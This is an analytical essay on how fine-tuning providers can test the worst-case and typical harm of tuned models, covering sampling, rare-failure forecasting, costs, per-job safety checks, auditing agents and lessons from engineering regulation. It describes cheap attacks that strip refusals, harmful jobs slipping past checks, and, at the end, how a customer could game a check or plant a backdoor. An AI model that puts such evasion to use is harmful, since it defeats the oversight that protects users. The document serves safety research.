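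The tester first needs a small trial to estimate the spread, and the provider's records to know the shares. The types also have to separate safe jobs from unsafe ones. Alpaca and ORCA would probably both count as "general requests", so that type would need a large sample or a finer division, perhaps by answer style or language.

Any such sample goes out of date as customers change. Suppose testing has shown that fewer than 1% of jobs fail, and then a new kind of job grows to a fraction e of the total while the rest stay the same. In the worst case every new job fails, and the limit rises to

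(1 − e) × 1% + e.

If 5% of jobs are new, the limit is almost 6%, six times what the tester reported. The mix of jobs can change suddenly, as when OpenAI closed its service to new customers. A new base model is a bigger change, because all the old results came from models trained from a different base model. A provider could keep the sample current by testing 25 recent jobs every week and reporting on the latest 300, but after a sudden change it would take 12 weeks to replace the whole sample.

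### Can testers forecast failures rarer than any in the sample?

A count of zero failures in 300 jobs doesn't distinguish models that barely passed from those that passed easily. Extreme-value extrapolation uses that difference. It estimates how quickly the highest scores rise as failures get rarer and assumes that they keep rising in the same way.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed the method for requests sent to a single model. For each request they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses usually has a p slightly above zero. They convert p to a score,

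ψ = −log(−log p),

and let S(ψ) be the fraction of requests that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores approximately follow a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to requests rarer than any they tested.

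Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 scores above −1.5 (a p of about 1%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.0 (about 7%). The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity. If that trend continues, p is 19% for the worst request in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000. No request in the test usually succeeded, but the forecast is that a deployment receiving 100,000 requests would include one that succeeds more than a third of the time.

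Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across the sample sizes they tried, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also note that the forecasts are sensitive to which requests are sampled, because they depend on only ten scores.

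A provider could try the same method on fine-tuning jobs by replacing each request with a job and p with the harm score of the finished model. It could then use the ten highest scores among 300 jobs to forecast the highest score among 30,000, with far less testing than running all 30,000. The forecast would estimate a far tail quantile of harm scores for the jobs customers run, but not W, because the method can only extrapolate from the distribution the tester sampled. The method also needs a smooth harm score, which the jumps between safe and unsafe datasets may rule out.

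The forecast depends on the straight line continuing and on the sample containing the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show what happens when these assumptions fail. They used real user prompts with a toxicity label to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

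*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It used 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably forecast the worst of the other 70%. But the 7,725 consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, split at random. Most queries would have had paraphrases in both parts, so the 30% sample almost certainly contained every important kind of query. A provider sampling customers' jobs can't assume that its sample will include every important kind of job.

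Tests on a random sample of jobs are likely to miss hostile ones. If one job in 1,000 is an attempt to remove refusals, a random sample of 300 contains no such job 74% of the time. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary customers, and a line fitted through them describes how ordinary jobs go wrong. In the earlier example of Service X, the ordinary jobs scored no higher than 20, and nothing in their scores suggested that the hostile job would score 95.

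Importance sampling deals with rare jobs by testing the suspicious ones more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each failure counts in proportion to

D(a) / q(a),

where D(a) is how often job a occurs in reality and q(a) is how often the tester selects it. If a provider's filter flags 1% of jobs and the tester draws half the sample from those, each flagged failure counts for 0.02 of a job and each unflagged failure for 1.98. This gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate with many more hostile jobs in the sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several recent methods for estimating rare events in language models, since sampling that imitates ordinary use becomes uninformative as the events get rarer. For fine-tuning, the gain depends on the filter. A hostile job that the filter passes as ordinary is only about half as likely to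 enter the sample as it would be under plain random sampling, and it counts for almost two jobs if it does.

Jones and colleagues also assume that users don't adapt to the model. A malicious customer who studies the result of each job and adjusts the next one will reach harmful settings more often than any sample of past jobs would suggest. To estimate how far such a customer could get, a tester has to run an adaptive search with the same number of attempts.

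## What does testing cost, and can checking every job replace it?

Training fees are low enough that a provider could afford most of these searches on a small model. In June 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to tune GPT-4o-mini on 14,624 Alpaca examples for five epochs, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. The same number of Dolly examples cost $37.95, because they contain more text. Even these costs led the team to repeat the job with different random seeds only on Alpaca, the cheaper dataset.

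Attackers' costs vary far more. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a second-hand account of an April 2026 evaluation, reports that an expert cut the open-weight model Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours' work. Wallace and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a seven-figure dollar budget for computing alone. The first two attacks only reduced refusals, whereas Wallace and colleagues also tried to add dangerous capability.

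### What would it cost to search the settings?

The example service in the previous section had 2,880 combinations of settings. The table shows what several ways of searching them would cost at the two fees that Fraser and colleagues paid. The last column uses $120, the average price of a job in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), where most of the jobs tuned more expensive models such as GPT-4.1.

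| Search | Runs | At $17.42 | At $37.95 | At $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array | 20 | $350 | $760 | $2,400 |
| Random sample of jobs | 300 | $5,200 | $11,400 | $36,000 |
| Adaptive search | 360 | $6,300 | $13,700 | $43,200 |
| Full grid | 2,880 | $50,200 | $109,300 | $345,600 |
| Full grid, five seeds | 14,400 | $251,000 | $546,000 | $1.7 million |
| Every chain of two jobs | About 2.8 million | $48 million | $105 million | $332 million |

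At these prices, a provider has no good financial reason to skip the pairwise array. Even the full grid would cost less than many companies spend on one engineer, and only the chains are too expensive to test.

These figures are rough. They are the prices customers pay, whereas a provider bears only the cost of its machines and any sales it gives up by using them. They also treat all runs as equally large, although one epoch should cost about a fifth as much as five on the same file. Prices also change: in *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning*, Microsoft (2026) announced lower per-token rates for reinforcement tuning of o4-mini and smaller grader models to help customers control the cost of scoring.

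The gpt-oss attacker's budget starts at one million dollars, which would pay for the full grid with five seeds nearly four times over at the lowest price. But the provider needs an expert dataset to measure how much it could improve a model's biology skills, because a grid run on ordinary files would reveal almost nothing about that.

### Evaluation, expert labour and delay

Testing a tuned model thoroughly can cost more than training it. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested small open models on 2,463 requests in four languages: 1,164 harmful requests, 999 harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and 300 ordinary tasks. One pass used 935,000 input tokens and 473,000 output tokens, which would cost about $2.80 at assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

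One pass isn't enough, though, because a supervised job can leave three usable checkpoints, and a model's answers vary with temperature and by chance. Testing three checkpoints five times at each of two temperatures takes 30 passes and costs about $85, more than twice as much as the more expensive of the two training runs. The tester also has to pay for a second model to grade the answers.

Human readers cost even more. Nikkumbh and colleagues had two native Korean speakers each judge two answers to each of 240 prompts, one from an original model and one from its tuned version. If each answer took a minute and the reader earned $50 an hour, one reader would cost $400. Doing this for all 2,880 models would cost over $1 million, so a tester would have to reserve human readers for the worst few models and a small random sample of the rest.

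Capability tests need people with scarcer skills. Wallace and colleagues published no labour costs, but five specialists working for three months at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost $375,000. Testing whether the model helps real people takes even longer. Hong and colleagues allowed the 153 participants in their laboratory trial almost 24,000 hours in total.

Expert work also accounts for most of the delay. One of the GPT-4o-mini jobs trained for about 42 minutes, according to OpenAI's log. A full grid of such jobs would take 85 days if run one after another, but less than a day on 100 sets of machines. An adaptive search is harder to speed up because each run depends on the last. Forty runs in a row, with 13 minutes of testing after each, would take about 37 hours, while collecting expert data takes weeks or months. When a launch date is fixed, the provider may drop the slow work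 first, as OpenAI did with METR's slower suggestions for gpt-oss.

### Costs per base model and costs per job

A provider pays for some tests once per base model and for others every time a customer submits a job. The average cost of testing per job is

F / N + v,

where F is the cost of the tests on the base model, N is the number of jobs customers run on it, and v is the cost of checking one job. F includes the helpful-only model, the search of settings and the capability training. Some of this spending carries over, since a provider can use the same expert data and test questions on its next model.

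The cost of testing per job depends heavily on the size of the service. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. A $1 million study spread over 200,000 jobs adds $5 to the cost of each. A small provider with 500 jobs would have to add $2,000 to each. It would do better to borrow another provider's datasets and methods or stop offering tuning on its most capable models.

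The provider also has limited time to recover the cost of testing. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano to shut down 18 months after its release. A new worst-case study of GPT-4.1 would make little financial sense for OpenAI now, because remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs for only another month.

Testing typical jobs costs a provider less than the table suggests, because its customers have already paid for the training and the finished models are on its own machines. Testing 25 recent models a week, with one $2.80 pass each, would cost under $4,000 a year. An outside researcher has to pay for training and guess what customers' files look like. For a worst-case test, the provider has to pay for training too, because the test needs jobs that customers may never have run.

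Testing 25 models a week costs so little that the provider could test every model instead. Testing each of 100,000 jobs once would cost about $280,000, and the provider would no longer need to find a representative sample. OpenAI and Microsoft already run automatic checks on every job.

### What do OpenAI and Microsoft check?

OpenAI blocks a finished model from deployment if too many of its answers fail in any one of 13 categories of harmful content. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of questions. In the GPT-4o-mini log, the check took about 13 minutes, nearly a third as long as the training.

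Having 13 separate thresholds raises the chance of a false alarm. If a safe model has a chance α of failing each category by bad luck, and the categories are independent, its chance of failing at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^13.

That is 1.3% with α at 0.1%, and 12% with α at 1%. In practice the categories overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide from July 2025, describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. If the model gives harmful answers more often than an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy it. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they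 pay nothing for a job that Microsoft blocks.

Microsoft stores only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects customers' privacy but discards the scores, which Microsoft could use to calculate the average harm of its customers' models, see how many had barely passed, and forecast rarer failures from the highest scores. Keeping the scores without the data would reveal little about any customer.

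There is some evidence that OpenAI's measures work on ordinary data. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, unlike the open models, became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests after tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds protection during training or when the model answers, but they couldn't tell which. But the tuned model that threatened to kill voters must have passed OpenAI's policy check, because OpenAI enables a model only after that check.

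OpenAI also advises customers to test their models themselves. When Fraser and colleagues did so, OpenAI flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because their safety test included requests to promote political beliefs. They couldn't resolve this before their deadline and dropped ten of the 440 questions. An ordinary customer who got the same warning might well stop testing.

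### Can an automatic grader judge a tuned model?

These checks rely on software to decide which answers are harmful, and fine-tuning can change how that software classifies them. Nikkumbh and colleagues tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A grading model called Qwen3Guard then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before tuning. The English rate showed no clear change, so a provider that tested only in English would have missed the problem. Leaving Korean out of the training data made no clear difference to the Korean result, so testing only in the languages of the customer's file isn't safe.

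The grader overstated the damage. Three Korean speakers from outside the team and one author read the answers without knowing which model had written them. The outside readers each found a real increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the grader's, and the author found no statistically clear increase. The grader also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the tuned model's answers to harmless Korean prompts, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

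A provider can't correct for this by raising the threshold a little, because the error depends on the language and the model. For Granite 4.1, a second small model, the increase on harmless Korean prompts was 13.1 points. Changing the grader might not help. On 30 Korean answers labelled by humans, Qwen3Guard agreed with the human label on 24, and three other graders agreed on 18, 20 and 22.

Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend scoring harmless prompts with the same grader, which would expose this kind of error, and asking a native speaker to read a sample. Scoring harmless prompts would be easy to add to a per-job check. Hiring a native speaker for every job would be too expensive, but a provider could do it for each new type of job or language.

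### What can an auditing agent find?

Fixed questions can also miss a model that is harmful only in situations they don't cover. Researchers have got harmful models past such checks, including the eight that Egler and colleagues tuned through OpenAI's service. Egler and colleagues propose an auditing agent, a language model that investigates one job at a time and chooses its own questions.

The agent can read the customer's training examples and compare the original and tuned models' answers to the same request. It can also have another model summarise the whole file, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to patterns it finds in the data, and write short programs. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider treats any job at or above a chosen score as hostile.

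Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, with instructions but no special training. It audited 13 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research, including one trained on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The other five were trained on harmless data: Alpaca, a second general collection, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of attack-model audits that the agent scored above a threshold, which was set to flag no more than 1% of harmless-model audits.

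| What the agent could use | Attack models detected |
|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% |
| Training data and both models | 20.3% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
| Training data, both models and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Training data, both models and the adapted test | 47.7% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

The first row is closest to what providers do now, though it doesn't measure OpenAI's or Microsoft's own check. Detection improved most when the agent could use what it read in the file to decide how to question the model. These percentages would probably be higher for crude attacks, because Egler and colleagues chose attacks that were hard to catch.

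The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. It comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% means one false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. One unlucky audit can also change the results a lot. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected only 4.2% of attack models with false alarms limited to 1%, but 59.5% with a 5% limit.

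Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, and Alpaca is known to weaken refusals. But the agent gave the protein model high scores because it took the training data for false medical information. A biotechnology company's accurate data could be mistaken for false information in the same way.

The audit that detected 20.3%, in which the agent could only read the data and question the models, took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average training fee. Egler and colleagues say that extra tools raise the cost, but they give no price for the full set. They also ran ten of the simple audits and gave the results to an eleventh agent, which also investigated on its own. This detected 50.7% at the 1% limit and 49.4% with no false alarms. If each of the eleven costs about $1, auditing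 100,000 jobs this way would cost $1.1 million, as much as a worst-case study at the bottom of the seven-figure range.

### How many honest customers would a check flag?

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if malicious jobs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers run 100,000 jobs and 10 of them are malicious. The check detects half the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches five malicious jobs and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 200 is for a malicious job.

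If m is the malicious share of all jobs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f).

The table keeps d at 50% and f at 1% and changes only the number of malicious jobs.

| Malicious jobs in 100,000 | Caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 34% |

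No provider has published what share of its jobs are malicious, so outsiders can't say which row is the most realistic. In the first row, detecting every malicious job would only double the share of correct flags, to 1%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half the flags to be right, the check could flag at most one harmless job in 20,000. Showing that level of accuracy with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm, while Egler and colleagues had 100 audits.

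Using two checks in sequence would reduce the cost and the number of false alarms. Suppose a cheap check flags 5% of harmless jobs and 80% of malicious ones, and only flagged jobs get an $11 audit with the rates above. The audits would cost $55,000 instead of $1.1 million, and the provider would flag 50 honest jobs and catch four malicious ones. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both might well flag an unusual but harmless file, and a skilled attacker's job might pass the first check and never reach the audit.

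The damage also depends on how the provider handles flagged jobs. If a person spends an hour on each of the 1,005 flagged jobs at $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $20,000 for every malicious job caught. Blocking them all automatically costs the provider less, but honest customers lose their models, and a provider that waives the fee for blocked jobs, as Microsoft does, would lose $120,000 in revenue at $120 a job.

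If the damage is accidental, the provider could offer to repair the model. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model to the training data. In two runs, this kept the share of flagged Korean answers at 6.2%, close to the original 5.2%. But the repaired model refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6%, so some customers might not want it.

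In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, though the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting, and it had flagged none of them. Another customer complains of spending time and money on a dataset only for OpenAI to block it a month later.

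*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a customer who was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into lists of steps. One dataset passed OpenAI's check, then failed it when the customer reran the job with the same seed and settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had since released an update to prevent the problem, and new jobs should work.

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm these accounts, and people rarely post when their job goes smoothly, so we can't tell from the threads how common wrongful blocks are. The second customer's experience could plausibly have happened even if OpenAI changed nothing. Suppose a check asks 100 questions in a category and fails any model that gives more than five bad answers. A model that answers badly 4% of the time would fail the check 21% of the time, and two checks of it would give different results about one time in three.

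### The worst job that would pass

A per-job check can't replace a worst-case test, but it changes what the test should look for. Without a check, the tester wants the most harmful model that any permitted job can produce. If the provider blocks some of those models, the tester wants the most harmful one that gets through:

W(pass) = max h(a), over all permitted jobs a that pass the check.

In the earlier example, the worst jobs scored 95 on Service X and 30 on Service Y. If both services reliably blocked the job built to remove refusals, the worst remaining scores would be 20 and 18, and the services would be almost equally safe. If X's check caught that job only half the time, a customer who tried twice would have a 75% chance of getting it through, and X's worst case would still be 95. A check that detects half of all attacks therefore reduces the average harm a lot but the worst case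 very little, unless the provider also limits retries.

The tester has to include the check in the search for W(pass) from the start, counting a job only if the provider would have released the model. Running the old search and then removing the jobs that fail won't work, because an ordinary search for the highest harm score is likely to concentrate on blatant jobs, which the check is most likely to block, and may never reach a less obvious job that passes. The tester also needs a separate measure of harm, because every model that passes will look safe if it is scored with the same questions and grader as the check.

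The checks described here do little to limit the capability that fine-tuning can add. OpenAI's 13 categories and Microsoft's four don't measure whether a model has become better at biology or at breaking into networks. A customer could upload expert material that a content filter wouldn't flag, so the worst job that passes the checks may be as bad as the worst one customers are permitted to run.

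W(pass) can also change when the provider updates its check, even if the limits on jobs stay the same. A provider that saves the models from its worst-case search can run the new check on all of them without retraining. Checking 360 models at 13 minutes each would take about 78 hours on one set of machines, or less than a day on four.

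## What do safety-critical engineering fields test against?

Each safety-critical engineering field sets a limit on what a product must survive, and that limit is rarely the worst case imaginable. A wing strong enough for any conceivable gust, for example, would be too heavy to fly. Several fields have had to change their limits after an accident or a fraud.

### Aircraft: the greatest expected load, times 1.5

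US rules for airliners define the limit load as the maximum load "to be expected in service", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The ultimate load is 1.5 times the limit load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

For a sharp pull-up, the rules set the minimum limit load as a multiple of the aircraft's weight:

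n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000),

where W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds, and n can't be less than 2.5 or have to exceed 3.8. The formula reaches 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so the minimum for any heavier airliner is 2.5 times its weight, or 3.75 times after applying the safety factor. Pilots occasionally exceed even that. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, describe a Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes in 1985. The forces on board reached as much as 5 g, twice the minimum limit load, and the aircraft survived.

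Within these limits, manufacturers must search for the worst case. They examine enough combinations of speed, weight and altitude to find the maximum load on each part, and try gusts from 30 to 350 feet long to find the most damaging. A fine-tuning provider could similarly find the range of settings that nearly all real jobs use, extend it somewhat, and search inside it for the most harmful result.

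Manufacturers can design for lower manoeuvre loads if the aircraft makes higher ones impossible. Similarly, a provider that enforces a maximum learning rate in software doesn't need to test higher rates. Advising customers against higher rates isn't enough to justify leaving them untested, as aviation regulators learned from pilots' use of the rudder.

The old rule on rudder loads assumed that a pilot would push one pedal fully, once. In November 2001, the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 pushed the pedals back and forth, and the tail fin broke off. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), which changed the rule, lists other cases in which pilots reversed the rudder repeatedly.

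| Flight | Rudder reversals | Highest load, as a multiple of the limit load |
|---|---|---|
| Interflug, Moscow, 1991 | Several | 1.55 |
| American 903, Florida, 1997 | Eight | 1.53 |
| American 587, New York, 2001 | Several | Above 1.5, and the fin broke off |
| Air Canada 190, Washington State, 2008 | Four | 1.29 |

The fins on the Interflug aircraft and American 903 held only because they were stronger than the rules required. Manuals and training had warned pilots against these rudder movements, but a survey found that many pilots still didn't know to avoid them. The FAA concluded that training alone wouldn't solve the problem. New designs must now withstand a full push of the rudder pedal followed by three full reversals, although Airbus and Textron had asked for only one reversal.

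The FAA chose three reversals because the load on the fin rises with each of the first few and then levels off. It didn't add the usual safety factor of 1.5 because repeated reversals are so rare. The FAA's *AC 25.353-1* describes the combined rudder tests as covering all the manoeuvre loads the agency expects from rudder commands. A provider could choose the length of its longest test run in the same way if the harm score levelled off with more training or more chained jobs. It would have to check this for each method, since in experiments harm has risen, levelled off or fallen with more epochs.

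### What the factor of 1.5 doesn't cover

The safety factor of 1.5 wasn't derived from a theory. According to Zipay and colleagues, American designers in the early 1920s couldn't predict loads accurately and used a nominal factor of 2. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, initially for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, partly because aircraft already built to roughly that strength were flying safely.

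The factor allows for occasional loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are thinner than assumed but within tolerance. Zipay and colleagues complain that engineers also expect it to cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak materials and misdrilled holes. They regard it as luck if the factor saves an aircraft with one of these faults.

A safety margin on a harm score has the same weakness. It can allow for random error in the score or for an attacker somewhat more skilled than the tester, but it can't make up for a test with no biology questions or a grader that can't read Korean.

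The expected load can also change after testing. According to a handbook hosted by AFGROW, a project that makes software for predicting crack growth, the US Air Force began training B-47 bomber crews to fly below 1,000 feet, where turbulence is worse, and refuelled the aircraft more often in the air. These changes made the bomber's loads markedly different from those its designers had expected, and the experience led to the Air Force's programme for monitoring structures. Likewise, a provider that tests against last year's jobs has to keep checking that customers still run them.

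### Three Mile Island: a small leak in a plant built for a large one

American nuclear plants had to survive a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Regulators chose this accident because it would drain the reactor fastest, and they assumed that a plant that could handle it could also handle smaller leaks.

John Kemeny, who chaired the commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, wrote in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979) that it began with an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the instruments, thought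 the system had too much water and cut back the flow. About half of the reactor core melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island criticised what it called a preoccupation with large breaks. A large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to handle it, whereas a small leak gives operators time to intervene, correctly or incorrectly. The commission also found that licence applicants only had to analyse accidents with a single failure, not two independent failures at once. Strict rules applied to equipment labelled "safety-related", but other equipment was largely exempt even when it could affect safety.

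Commissioner Pigford, in *Supplemental View*, pointed out that engineers had analysed and predicted accidents of this type before 1979. The people running the plant hadn't learned to recognise the danger. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency flow. The commission found that the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collected large amounts of operating experience but had no systematic way to look for patterns in it.

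The mathematics of the two fine-tuning tests rules out this kind of surprise only if both use the same harm score and the search has found the maximum. In that case, the average harm score T can't exceed the maximum W, so a provider that has shown W to be acceptable shouldn't need to measure T. But which accident is worst depends on the measure. A large break lets water escape fastest, but other accidents are more likely to confuse an operator.

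A provider could make the same mistake by spending its whole testing budget on expert biology training. Its equivalent of the small leak might be a company that raises the learning rate to improve its summaries. The model loses some refusals, and the provider's check misses the change. As an invented example, if 5% of 200,000 jobs badly weakened refusals and the check missed 10% of those, 1,000 of the weakened models would reach users. Testing the jobs and the check separately might not reveal this combination.

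### Counting accidents by frequency

Nuclear engineers already had a method that would have drawn attention to small leaks. Probabilistic risk assessment starts with a list of events that could begin an accident, then traces what happens if each pump, valve or operator does or doesn't work as intended. It estimates the total frequency of reactor damage as

F = Σ f(i) × P(i),

where f(i) is how often starting event i occurs and P(i) is the chance that it leads to damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large break happens once in 10,000 years of operation and a small leak once in 500, and that each has a 1% chance of damaging the core. Small leaks then cause 20 times as much damage as large breaks. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975, had done this calculation in detail and found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk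 than large pipe breaks.

This method works well for accidental damage from fine-tuning. A provider could estimate how often customers submit each type of data, how often that type weakens refusals, how often the check misses the damage, and how many people use the resulting models. It could then see which step would be most worth improving, even if its estimate of the total was poor.

Deliberate attacks are harder to handle this way because their frequency depends on the defence. Weak emergency pumps don't make a pipe break more often, but an attacker who finds a kind of job that passes the check may submit it a hundred times and tell others.

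### Nuclear security: naming the attacker

For sabotage and theft, the NRC describes the attackers that plant operators must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The eCFR section *Purpose and scope* describes them as well trained, willing to die, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They may come in several groups through different entrances, and an insider may give them information or join the attack. Operators must also prepare for a cyberattack and for a vehicle bomb on land or water. The threat depends partly on the site, and some spent-fuel stores don't have to defend against bombs brought by boat.

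The NRC expects operators to defend against this attacker with "high assurance". It has had such a rule since 1979 and revises it as threats change. *Design Basis Threat* (2007) turned into a general rule the stricter requirements that the NRC had imposed on plants after the attacks of September 2001. The public text leaves out details such as the number of attackers, which the NRC shares only with people who need to know them. The NRC also stages mock attacks on each plant about every three years to test the guards and fences together instead of relying on a written plan.

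The NRC decided in 2007 not to require nuclear plant operators to defend against a hijacked airliner, which it considered the government's job. Operators still have to prepare for such an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) notes that a 2009 rule required plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats.

A design basis threat for a tuning service might be one person with $10,000, three weeks, ten accounts and a dataset already perfected on an open-weight model. Few company policies are nearly that specific. The threat would also include an insider, as the nuclear rule does, perhaps an employee who reveals the thresholds of the per-job check or approves a flagged job. The provider would then have a test it could finish, in which it gives a team exactly those resources and sees whether the team succeeds with every safeguard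 switched on.

This approach applies to fine-tuning better than any other in this section because it doesn't require a physical model of how fine-tuning causes harm. The hard part is deciding how strong an attacker to assume. For nuclear plants, a regulator decides this and knows the confidential details, but no outsider could check whether OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for dangerous biology were sensible.

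### Opioids: testing how people tamper with a product

Drug makers, much like fine-tuning providers, have to consider people who deliberately misuse a product they bought or obtained legally. Some opioid tablets release their dose slowly, and people who want a stronger effect may crush them to snort or inject. Manufacturers have responded with tablets that are hard to crush or that turn into a gel.

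The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how to test opioids designed to resist abuse in *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids: Evaluation and Labeling* (2015). Laboratory staff first try to defeat the protection, using simple household tools and more sophisticated methods. Researchers then measure how quickly the drug reaches the blood when people take the tampered product, and ask experienced recreational users how much they like it compared with an unprotected version. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer studies whether abuse has fallen. The FDA uses the word "deterrent" because it accepts that a determined person may still succeed.

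Opana ER, a slow-release painkiller made by Endo, shows why the last step matters. In 2012, Endo introduced a version that was harder to crush. The FDA refused to let Endo advertise this as a deterrent, partly because people could still prepare the drug for injection. Many who had snorted the old tablets began injecting the new ones. In 2015, health officials traced an HIV outbreak of about 180 cases in Indiana largely to people sharing needles to inject the drug. The FDA asked Endo to withdraw it in 2017, and Endo did.

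Tablets that were harder to snort may therefore have made the drug more dangerous overall. A fine-tuning provider that screens out openly harmful files could push attackers towards harmless-looking data, which is harder to detect, or towards open-weight models that nobody monitors. Its tests should include the method an attacker would try next. Recording how much effort each method takes would also be more useful than recording only a pass or fail, since a defence that turns an evening's work into a month's will stop most people who are just curious but few who are determined.

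### Diesel engines: a known test and a zone around it

For decades, US regulators approved heavy-truck engines by running them through a fixed sequence of speeds and loads in a laboratory. The sequence was meant to represent ordinary driving, so this was a test of typical jobs. In 1998, seven manufacturers settled government claims that they had programmed engines to run cleanly during the test but switch on the highway to a fuel-saving mode that emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

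The Environmental Protection Agency kept the fixed test and added limits for what it called the not-to-exceed zone, a broad range of engine speeds at 30% or more of maximum torque and power. Anywhere in the zone, emissions averaged over as little as 30 seconds had to stay below a cap, usually 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory standard. A manufacturer could no longer pass by controlling emissions only at the operating points in the published test, because an inspector could choose any other point in the zone.

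The zone excluded light loads, so most slow city driving didn't count. The EPA later found that only a small part of trucks' real driving produced valid measurements.

Volkswagen's fraud involved diesel cars, which the truck rules didn't cover. The cars detected the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. They ran the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. In September 2015, the EPA accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

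A customer could game a per-job check in a similar way. Someone who knows the categories and the usual style of question could add refusals of those questions to a harmful dataset, or plant a backdoor. The provider could make this harder by changing the questions for every job. It can also inspect what a hosted model does in use, as the researchers did with cars on the road.

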